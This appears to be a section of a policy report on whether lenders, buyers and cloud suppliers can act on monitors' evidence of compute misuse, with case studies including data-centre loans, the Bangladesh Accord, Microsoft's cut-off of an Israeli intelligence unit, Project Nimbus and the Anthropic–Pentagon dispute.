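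Aldred reports in *Nomura Struggles to Selldown Funded $120M 4Y Private Credit Facility* that the Japanese bank Nomura paid out all of a four-year, $120 million loan to Firmus, a Singapore data-centre company, and then struggled to sell parts of the loan to other investors, who were worried about American export controls on the chips. Nomura had the same reason to worry but no further payment to withhold as leverage.

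### One shared agreement or separate loans

Banks usually split a big loan between them. In a *syndicated* loan, several lenders sign one agreement with the same covenants and receive the same reports. After signing, a lender typically cannot call a default unless lenders holding a set share of the money, often about two thirds, agree.

Alternatively, each lender can set its own terms in a separate contract. The borrower may then look for the most lenient lender. But separate loans often contain a *cross-default* clause, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on the others. If one lender acts, the rest may quickly follow to avoid being repaid last.

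The table gives the chance that a borrower loses its funding, assuming lenders decide independently and hold equal shares. The figures are illustrative, like those for the three clouds.

| Arrangement | Each lender is willing to act with probability 0.3 | Each lender is willing to act with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One lender | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Three lenders, two must agree | 0.22 | 0.90 |
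| Nine lenders, six must agree | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Three separate loans, and one default brings down all | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Three separate loans, and funding ends only if all three leave | 0.03 | 0.51 |

A syndicate of nine lenders is very unlikely to act when the evidence troubles only a few of them, but it is more likely to act than a single lender when the evidence troubles most of them. Voting therefore helps a monitor whose findings every bank must take seriously, such as a regulator's decision, and works against a monitor whose findings alarm only a minority. Each lender also has a reason to leave the checking to the others, as in the common-agency problem, where several parties try to influence the same agent.

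A small lender has more say before signing than after. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026) reports that JPMorgan and Citigroup each put $120.28 million into a $2.8 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. That is about 4.3% each, far too little to call a default under a two-thirds rule. According to Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026), when Bridge sought to enlarge the loan to as much as $6.6 billion, the two banks asked for new terms that made Bridge responsible for following American chip rules. A breach could then let the banks call a default. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms. Dina relays Bloomberg's reporting from unnamed sources, and the documents could still change. If the clause stays in a shared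 agreement, lenders that never asked for it should benefit too.

When there are more lenders, more people can leak information. Three clouds may each hold only part of the records about a deployment, whereas every member of a lending syndicate gets the same file. In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders in a memo that Megaspeed, a cloud company the US suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, would no longer occupy space in Bridge's Malaysian data centre. The memo reached the press. It gave no reason for the change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Bridge was then trying to double its loan to at least $5 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), so it may have dropped the tenant to reassure the banks, but the American investigation alone would also explain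 the decision. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no evidence of diversion.

### The clothing brands in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,138 garment workers. Within weeks, 40 clothing brands and retailers signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with two global trade unions and eight Bangladeshi ones. The brands were the factories' customers, not their lenders, but the factories depended on their orders, which makes the Accord the best-documented test of what many funders can do under one rule. By July 2015, the number of brands had reached 220, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

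The Bangladesh Accord was legally binding for five years. WSR Network's *WSR Success Story Bangladesh Accord* (2017) describes its steering committee, which had three brand representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair appointed by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards. Inspectors worked for the Accord rather than for any single brand. They checked fire, electrical and structural safety and published the results for each factory.

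A factory lost its customers for refusing to make repairs, not for failing an inspection. The Accord first sent a notice and then a warning, then met the factory's managers and the brands to agree on deadlines and on how the factory could afford the work. If that failed, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from the factory, so no brand had to fear that a competitor would take its place as a customer.

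By May 2017, the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) recorded 578 suppliers that had reached some stage of this procedure and 71, about one in eight, that the brands had to drop. Some of the remaining cases were still open, so these figures don't give a final success rate, but they suggest that most factories gave way or at least avoided the last step. The Accord's successor, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), uses the same stages. Its *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2025) lists 221 factories escalated to the first stage, 105 to the second and one to the third, and 447 de-escalated.

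By the fourth anniversary, inspectors had found more than 122,000 hazards, and factories had fixed 77% of those from the first round of inspections. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* reports that the share reached 81% later in 2017, although only 107 factories had finished every repair from that round. The trade publication Just Style later gave a rate of 91%, after nearly 56,000 inspections at more than 2,400 factories.

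These averages give a missing exit sign the same weight as a weak column. Hepburn's study, written as the Accord approached its end in 2018, used the Accord's inspection data and found that about half of the structural problems remained unsolved, with many of those repairs more than two years late. Structural repairs cost the most and take the longest, and structural failure caused the Rana Plaza collapse. Since January 2026, the Accord's reports have used a revised method that gives separate figures for the items that matter most for saving lives.

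A rival group of mostly American brands, including Gap, ran the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety over the same five years, without unions as partners in the agreement. Gap had declined to sign an earlier binding deal in 2012 and kept its own factory monitoring, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, which took part in the negotiations. In its final report, the Alliance claimed a repair rate of 93% and safety training for close to 1.6 million workers, according to Just Style. The two groups together had nearly 250 brands, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which leaves only around 30 for the Alliance.

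The Alliance reported a 93% repair rate without a binding agreement, but this cannot settle whether the Accord's binding rule was necessary. Each programme calculated its own rate and counted only the factories still enrolled, so dropping a factory that refuses repairs raises the average. Some factories also supplied brands in both programmes and had to satisfy the Accord's inspectors anyway. The comparison does show that two groups of very different size could both get most repairs done when each group acted together.

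The Accord also needed permission from people outside the agreement. In 2019 it could continue for a 281-day transition period only after making a deal with the factory owners' association.

### The World Bank and the Uzbek cotton harvest

For decades the government of Uzbekistan sent students and public employees, including teachers and nurses, to pick cotton each autumn. The World Bank was financing farming and irrigation there, and in 2013 Uzbek campaigners complained to its Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people affected by Bank projects. The Bank then added conditions on forced and child labour to its loan agreements, and could suspend a loan if it received credible evidence of a breach in the project area. In 2014 the International Labour Organization agreed with the Bank to monitor the harvest.

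In its early reports, the ILO found little child labour but warned that the way officials recruited adults carried a risk of coercion. After some 11,000 interviews, it estimated that 93% of pickers in the 2018 harvest had worked voluntarily, which left around 170,000 who had not. By 2021 it estimated that about 1% were coerced.

In 2017, Human Rights Watch and the Uzbek-German Forum for Human Rights disputed the earlier findings. Their own interviews found forced labour inside the area of a Bank-financed irrigation project. They also objected that the ILO's monitoring relied on the official trade union federation, which was close to the government, and that officials had told pickers what to say to the monitors. A frightened nurse would be unlikely to tell a stranger accompanied by an official that she was there against her will. The two organisations asked the Bank to suspend its loans,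 but it did not.

The Bank had a strong formal right but good reasons not to use it. Stopping an irrigation project would have hurt the farmers it was meant to help. A cloud provider faces the same problem when its customer is a hospital. The Bank also needed the government's permission to do any monitoring. Forced labour did decline sharply, but several hundred clothing brands were refusing Uzbek cotton during the same years and a new president began reforms after 2016, so nobody can say how much the loan condition contributed.

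### Who lends to AI data centres, and what they check

The largest cloud companies pay for most of their data centres with their profits and with money borrowed in their own name. Big technology companies will together spend more than $730 billion on AI in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia partners Wall Street giants to raise $640 billion for AI infrastructure*. A bank that lends to Microsoft has a claim on the whole company but little say over any one data centre.

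Smaller companies depend more on their lenders. *Neoclouds*, which buy AI chips and rent out the computing, and the firms that build data centres for them often use *project finance*, borrowing against one site or one batch of chips. The lenders rely on the project's own income for repayment, so they write detailed covenants about it. Some of these lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money but are not banks. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* cites Bloomberg data showing that loans to data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have grown from almost nothing to more than $49 billion since 2023.

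Lenders in project finance usually appoint an *independent engineer*, whom the borrower pays but who reports to the lenders. The engineer reviews the design, budget, power supply and cooling, and certifies that the builder has reached a milestone before the lenders release the next part of the loan. This outside inspection can hold up funding, but it covers whether the data centre will work and cover its costs, so the engineer has no reason to ask what the tenants' models do.

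The main financial covenant compares income with debt:

$$\text{coverage ratio} = \frac{\text{yearly cash after operating costs}}{\text{yearly interest and repayments}}$$

Lenders' covenants can protect a customer that misuses compute. Suppose a data centre has 150 in cash each year to cover 100 in debt payments, a ratio of 1.5, and its covenant requires at least 1.2. If a tenant that brings in 50 leaves, the ratio falls to 1.0 and the operator is in breach. A monitor who proves that this tenant is misusing compute would be asking the operator to default on its loan, unless a new tenant is ready to move in, as Bridge was when it replaced Megaspeed.

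The reported conduct clauses mostly concern legal compliance. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, says in NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips* that its standard terms include warranties of compliance with domestic and international laws. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to write covenants and information rights that track changes in a data centre's customers, ownership and end uses. These terms come closest to covering the information a monitor would want, but their purpose is to establish whether a Chinese company is behind the tenant.

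None of these reported terms covers safety tests, model behaviour or harm to the people a model is used on. Most loan agreements are private, so such a covenant could exist unreported. A warranty of legal compliance would also make any AI safety law that applied to the borrower a condition of the loan, without a new clause. It would not do the same for a cloud provider's usage conditions or a voluntary pledge.

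Lenders sometimes attach conditions unrelated to repayment. In Standard Chartered's *SGD643 million loan backs Singtel's next-gen data centre*, the Singapore telecoms company Singtel explains that sustainability-linked loans set environmental targets and that banks offer slightly lower interest rates in return. A loan could reward regular outside safety audits in the same way. But a slightly lower rate is a small incentive for a company that would have to give up a profitable customer to earn it.

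A lender with a guarantee loses less if a project fails, so it has less reason to study the tenants or listen to a monitor. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease a large data centre, according to Business Today's *Nvidia pauses revenue sharing deals with AI cloud firms amid scrutiny* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that the company may provide support of "up to 25% of an opportunity". Ten banks may fund a data centre while one chip maker carries much of the risk and also sells the chips.

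### Why the banks stopped at Aolani

In the autumn of 2026 Aolani, a Singapore neocloud, was inviting banks to join a $480 million loan. The loan would have paid for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was going to use. Aolani (2026) had already announced an agreement with Nvidia in September that included revenue-sharing and credit support.

On 16 November the US government announced a rule requiring licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries. Banks paused work on the loan. Bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or staying out, and some privately described the loan as dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its lenders to comply.

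Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* relays a different account from the Financial Times, in which the funders reacted to a supplier's move. Nvidia had told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to four countries in the region, and bankers had stopped about $500 million of credit to Aolani while the shipments were in doubt. This explanation is plausible, because a loan to buy chips makes no sense if the chips will not arrive. But the bankers in the Straits Times report feared that the loan itself would break the new rule, and both Nvidia and the banks were responding to the same government announcement. The case shows that a supplier and funders can pull back at about the same time, but not that Nvidia's halt caused the banks' decision.

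The lenders also stopped before they had paid anything, when stopping would cost them least. A loan that had already been signed met the same obstacle. In September, Citigroup, ING and other banks agreed to lend up to $3.1 billion to Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud whose shareholders include Nvidia, but Zankore had not drawn on the loan. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* reports that the lenders now want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia, and that efforts to bring in more lenders have stalled. Lenders may cancel signed but undrawn loans if a borrower fails to get a licence.

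Within about two weeks the caution had spread beyond the two American banks that had asked Bridge for a new clause. NDTV reports that one bank declined a $372 million loan for a data centre that serves Alibaba, and that a fund stayed out of a $300 million loan for chips that Tencent would use. Singapore's three big banks and Standard Chartered were asking their data-centre clients who used the chips. This fits the voting model, in which a syndicate ignores weak evidence but acts almost in unison when every lender faces the same danger. Each lender feared American punishment. Journalists had reported on Megaspeed for months, and bankers were already voicing private worries in January, but most lenders changed their behaviour only after the rule.

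### What carries over to computing

The Accord's central mechanism would work for computing. Several lenders could agree in advance that they will all withhold the next payment if an independent inspector finds a specified breach and the borrower does not fix it. This would remove each lender's fear that a rival bank will take the business. The agreement would be easiest to write into a syndicated loan, because the lenders already share one contract and one set of reports.

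Inspection would be much harder than it is for a fire door, which will probably still be there next month. A data-centre tenant can change its model overnight, and the operator often cannot see what the tenant runs. The lender is even further removed, since it deals with the data-centre company, which may rent to a neocloud, which rents to a developer, which sells to the deployer. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that existing computing contracts may not provide the customer information that the export rule now requires. Checking how a deployer treats people would require even more information.

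Clothing brands place new orders every season, so they can keep threatening to stop, while a lender's threat weakens once it has paid out the loan. AI companies may be more exposed to lenders' threats than ordinary property borrowers, because they keep coming back for money to buy newer chips. Bridge already had a $2.8 billion loan and was asking for billions more when it dropped Megaspeed. A good time for a monitor to present its evidence is therefore when a company is raising money.

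The Uzbek case suggests that it matters who does the monitoring. An independent engineer or safety auditor paid by the borrower has an interest in being hired again, and evaluators of AI models have the same problem. Under the Accord, unions held as many seats as brands and could take a brand to arbitration for failing to meet its obligations. They did so against two brands in 2016, and both cases ended in settlements. No lender in the data-centre deals has given an outside party similar power, and journalists learn the terms of the loan agreements from bankers who choose to disclose them.

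## What happened when outsiders reported a breach to a cloud supplier?

Microsoft reacted to journalists, whereas the banks that stopped lending to Aolani were reacting to the American government. In August 2025 three news organisations published evidence that an Israeli military intelligence unit was breaking Microsoft's usage conditions, and 50 days later the company cut off part of the unit's service. The Israeli military also buys computing from Amazon and Google, under a contract that reportedly forbids them to cut off service in this way. The two contracts are useful to compare because the customer is the same.

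### The review that found nothing

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. Its project with Microsoft began after a 2021 meeting between Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander at the time, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's reporting. From 2022 the unit reportedly used Azure to store phone calls intercepted in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources told reporters that the unit's own servers could not hold the calls of a whole population, according to Berger (2025), *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit meant to store.

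Because employees and campaigners were objecting to its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft (2025) reported in May of that year that they had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

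Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own machines or what the ministry runs on other companies' clouds. Neither limit applied to the recordings, which were on Microsoft's own servers in the Netherlands. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that, according to leaked Microsoft documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data there by July 2025, and that nobody has established how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

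Microsoft could have seen from its billing records that the account was large, but not that the files were phone calls. Microsoft does not open customers' files in such investigations, so the reviewers could learn what the files were only from an employee who knew.

### What the reporters added

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call described a system that collected millions of calls a day and let officers replay and analyse them. Their reporting drew on leaked documents and on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Intelligence sources said the military had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

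Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Microsoft confirmed that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use and called the new allegations "additional and precise". The precision probably mattered a great deal, because a reviewer who knows the unit, the service and the country can go straight to the right accounts and emails instead of searching everything for any harm an army has done with Azure.

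Covington did not open the unit's files either. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the reviewers had read the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access" given the company's promises to customers.

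Microsoft therefore never confirmed for itself what the files contained. It treated outside testimony about the contents, together with its own records of the account, as enough. It also gave the ministry a chance to show its use had been legitimate, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company does not say what the ministry replied, but it kept the suspension in place.

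Heim and colleagues think a provider cannot act against one model without looking at the customer's code or data. Microsoft's case is more hopeful for monitors, because it was able to act against a storage project without doing so. Once outsiders had told it what the subscriptions involved were for, it could identify them from its business records.

### Why Microsoft was willing to act

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions held by Israel's Ministry of Defense, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept the rest of its business with the ministry, such as software and cybersecurity work. This cost Microsoft less revenue than ending the whole relationship would have, and it protected the company from accusations of leaving Israel open to cyberattacks.

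The contract also made the cut-off easier. Microsoft says the ministry is a standard commercial customer, under the same terms as any other. Those terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so Microsoft could present the cut-off as enforcing a rule the ministry had accepted. There is no report of a penalty for ending the services early.

Doing nothing, on the other hand, was getting harder for Microsoft. Protesters had gathered at its headquarters and at a European data centre, a group of workers called No Azure for Apartheid wanted the company to end all its ties to the Israeli military, and investors were complaining. In the same month as the cut-off, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The data's location added a legal risk. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a report in the Israeli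 business newspaper Globes, says the company was thought to be worried about its exposure to European law.

It is unclear how much of this was the reporters' doing. Staff had protested before the May review and Microsoft had stopped nothing, which suggests that protest was not enough by itself. But nobody knows what Microsoft would have done with the same evidence and no protests. Irish Examiner attributes the decision directly to the investigation, but this is the Guardian's account of its own impact. Smith's thanks to the newspaper are better evidence, since Microsoft had little to gain by exaggerating its critics' contribution.

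### The unit moved its data first

The recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, seem to have left the Netherlands within days of the report, in early August. Microsoft disabled the storage about seven weeks later, when it probably held little data. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon answered the Guardian's request for comment.

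A move that fast is technically plausible. 8,000 terabytes is $6.4 \times 10^{16}$ bits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 7.4 days, and several connections could transfer faster. Stored files also don't need to be rewritten, unlike software built for one provider's chips.

The unit was also already using Amazon's servers. A +972 investigation, reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, had found some intelligence from the surveillance of Gaza on them. Microsoft therefore looks like a single source (the supplier the unit chose) rather than a sole source (the only one available).

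Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that the military's operations were not damaged, Berger reports. An Israeli official told CNN much the same, according to Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. Officials in that position would play down any loss, but the early transfer makes their claim about the data believable. It is weaker evidence about the AI services, because the unit reportedly also used Azure to transcribe and translate, and rebuilding such a system elsewhere takes work. No one has published how long the rebuilding took or whether the unit finished it.

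The published report alerted the unit as well as Microsoft. A monitor could avoid this by taking its evidence to the supplier privately first, but it would have to trust the supplier not to tell the customer, and it would give up the publicity that pressures the supplier to act. The unit probably also made the recordings harder for European regulators to reach by moving them out of the European Union.

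### What has happened since

No public source confirms that the recordings reached Amazon. In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft mentions only public reporting that the ministry apparently planned to move them to a competitor.

The evidence of a wider shift is better. According to estimates in Globes in May 2026, military computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in the preceding months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as office software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. If so, Microsoft lost more business than the services it disabled. Part of the shift may have other causes, since the government had been urging its departments to use Amazon and Google for years.

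As part of the inquiry, a team from Microsoft's headquarters went to Israel to look at the sales department that dealt with the ministry. Microsoft then announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli business, would leave. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office. Globes links the departures to a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on that.

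Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use*, add that the inquiry considered whether some employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the military. Several employees there who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. This may explain why the May review failed. If the people who knew about the recordings were reluctant to talk, interviewing dozens of employees would not have helped much, and only outside sources could have revealed them. This explanation is an inference, since Microsoft has not said whom the first reviewers interviewed.

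Before the inquiry closed, Access Now, Amnesty International and other groups called on Microsoft to publish its findings. According to the five-page summary that followed, Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The summary does not mention the departures. Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more carefully before signing them, check how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances, look again at how customers use its products when circumstances change, give staff more guidance, and let them report concerns anonymously.

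The anonymous channel could raise the chance of detection, because employees no longer have to choose between staying silent and leaking. But the reports go to Microsoft, and none of the five changes lets an outside monitor start a review or see its results, so the next reporters will again depend on leaks.

### The contract that Microsoft did not get

In 2021 Israel chose Amazon and Google to move its ministries' and military's data to the cloud, in a tender called Project Nimbus. Microsoft also bid but lost. The contract is worth $1.2 billion and runs for an initial seven years, according to an investigation by +972, Local Call and the Guardian, republished by The Wire. Both companies agreed to build data centres inside Israel, which keeps the data further from foreign regulators.

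The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes a 63-page overview of the contract terms that the Israeli government posted on its procurement website. Israel adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, and these "Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". The government may use any service in the supplier's catalogue. The adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with the ordinary ones.

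In December 2020, before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives in an email that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract", under which the government could change the terms on its own and Google would have almost no ability to sue it for damages over breaches of the permitted uses.

The three news organisations described the ban on suspension in October 2025, based on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents. According to The Wire, the contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials designed the clause to defeat the kind of pressure that later worked on Microsoft. They had worried that employees, shareholders or campaigners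 might push the companies to leave, or that human rights groups might sue them in Europe.

Police or prosecutors who order a cloud provider to hand over data can often forbid it to tell the customer. Under another reported term of Nimbus, the provider would reveal such an order by paying Israel a sum based on the dialling code of the country concerned, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the provider could not safely give even that hint, it would pay 100,000 shekels. The customer would then know about an inspector's secret court order and could move or delete any data the provider had not yet handed over.

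### What Google, Amazon and Israel say

Google denies the reports. According to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, a spokesperson said that the "accusations in this reporting are false" and that it was absurd to imply any involvement in illegal activity. The spokesperson added that "an RFP does not reflect a final contract", referring to a request for proposals, in which a buyer tells bidders what it wants. Google also said it had been very clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus, and that nothing had changed.

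Amazon said it respects customers' privacy, does not discuss its relationship with them without their consent, and has no "visibility into their workloads". It denied having "any processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations" when it receives a binding order.

A spokesperson for Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law was baseless. But the spokesperson also said both companies were "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", and declined to disclose them.

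Amazon's denial covers the coded payments but not the ban on suspension. Google's denial is broader, but its point about the RFP is weaker if, as The Wire says, the leak included a finalised version of the contract. Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and its claim that its own policies govern Nimbus is hard to reconcile with Israel's published overview. The adjusted terms are therefore well documented. The evidence for the ban on suspension is good, but it comes from papers that only the reporters and their sources have seen.

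### Evidence against Amazon

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported, in a new investigation by two of the same reporters, that an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The department keeps records on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It wanted to analyse the photographs with Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, and reportedly told Amazon about the upload, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The military would not comment on its contracts.

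*The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), a summary highly critical of the companies, acknowledges that nobody has shown where these photographs came from, how many different people appear in them, or that Rekognition led to any particular arrest or airstrike. The upload happened more than a year before Unit 8200 left Azure, so it does not show that the unit's recordings reached Amazon.

Amazon again answered that it has no visibility into what customers run. This is probably true, but Microsoft had no such visibility either, and Covington's review still worked without opening any customer files. Amazon could search its own emails and billing records in the same way. If the military did announce the upload, there should be some record of it. Amazon does not promise a search in its quoted reply, but the report is too recent to rule one out.

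La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian* notes that Amazon barred police from using Rekognition in June 2020 and extended the ban in May 2021 until further notice. So Amazon can refuse a whole class of customer when its contracts allow it to.

### How a contract removes leverage in advance

Under the reported Nimbus terms, there may be no breach for a monitor to report. A journalist who proved mass surveillance to Microsoft could point to a Microsoft rule against it, but a customer entitled to use any service for any purpose breaks no supplier rule by doing the same. The evidence can still embarrass Amazon, but it gives Amazon no contractual ground for ending the deal.

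Even if the company wants to leave, the ban on suspension raises the contract penalties $K$ in the expected-loss model until almost no amount of bad publicity outweighs them. A monitor can respond only by further increasing the company's expected loss from inaction or by finding a law that overrides the contract. Israeli officials seem to have recognised the second possibility, since they noted that a foreign order might force the companies to break either the contract or the law.

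Competition between suppliers helped Israel get these terms. Microsoft reportedly lost the tender partly because it refused some of them. When several clouds can do the job, a customer can choose the one that imposes the fewest conditions, and a monitor has no say because there is no breach to report yet. Nimbus has two suppliers, but that doesn't help a monitor after signing because both accepted the same restriction. Israel settled the terms before signing, whereas the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic concerned conditions in a contract already in force.

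Microsoft's decision may make such clauses more common. Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones, if those suppliers can cut them off at will. Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 about relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres. Berger also questions how well companies can judge these cases. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to surveillance and not only to hosting it, should also worry about what an army writes in Word. He still thinks a supplier may be the only effective check where courts defer to the military, and suggests that lawmakers consider how to regulate suppliers' discretion.

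The clause runs for seven years from 2021. Unless Israel can extend the contract on the same terms, Amazon and Google will be able to renegotiate or leave in 2028. A monitor with evidence about Nimbus may have more influence in the year before that than at any time since the tender.

### Other explanations for the difference

The contract is a likely reason that Amazon has not acted as Microsoft did, but the cases differ in other ways. Microsoft's customer had stored the data in the European Union, where Microsoft faced legal risk, while Amazon's had stored it in Israel. The evidence against Microsoft described a system that ran for years and fed into airstrikes, whereas the photographs in Amazon's case are one upload with an uncertain result. Amazon has also had only days to respond, compared with months for Microsoft.

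Amazon might also have done nothing under an ordinary contract. No public report describes Google or Amazon trying to suspend an Israeli service and being stopped by the clause, so its force is untested. A company may find it convenient to have given up the power to act, because it can then tell critics that the contract prevents it from acting.

We also can't tell from these cases how often a supplier acts on outside evidence. Microsoft's cut-off became famous partly because it was the first time a large American technology company had openly imposed a sanction on Israel. Suppliers that quietly ignored a complaint would leave no such record. An army at war that has its own servers and already uses a second cloud can also replace a supplier more easily than most deployers can.

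## Can a government customer force a supplier to give up its conditions?

Israel reportedly dealt with its cloud suppliers' conditions before it signed the Nimbus contract. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tried to remove Anthropic's conditions after working under them for about two years. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop two. The department then banned the company from its supply chain and took about seven months to move its work to other models.

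Anthropic supplies a model, not the computers that run it, so the dispute applies to compute providers only by analogy. It is still useful because Anthropic sued, and the court papers contain much that would normally stay private in a commercial dispute.

### How the military came to depend on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, announced that they would offer Claude to these agencies on Palantir's platform, hosted by AWS. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. This kind of deployment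 had three layers of suppliers: the model developer, the integrator that built the model into military software, and the cloud provider.

Claude was probably the only frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in regular use on classified networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) cites Anthropic's claim in June 2024 to be the first company to put such models there. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, as saying in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He had a reason to exaggerate because he was defending the switch away from Anthropic, but nothing in the court record contradicts him. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their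 AI on classified systems.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

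In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for staff. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to it and its contractors "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

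Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in emails to Michael. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

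The government argued that elected authorities should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over those decisions. Michael objected to terms that went beyond the law. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits, which would hardly be practical in the middle of an operation.

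Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two sides mostly disagreed about who sets the limit. The government's position has a democratic basis, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, while nobody elected Anthropic's board. Anthropic answered that a seller may refuse to supply a product for a job the product does badly, and that a promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law is out of date.

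The disagreement is sharpest on surveillance. American agencies can legally buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine that data into files on millions of people. Parnell can therefore sincerely call mass surveillance illegal while Amodei sincerely fears a legal version of it.

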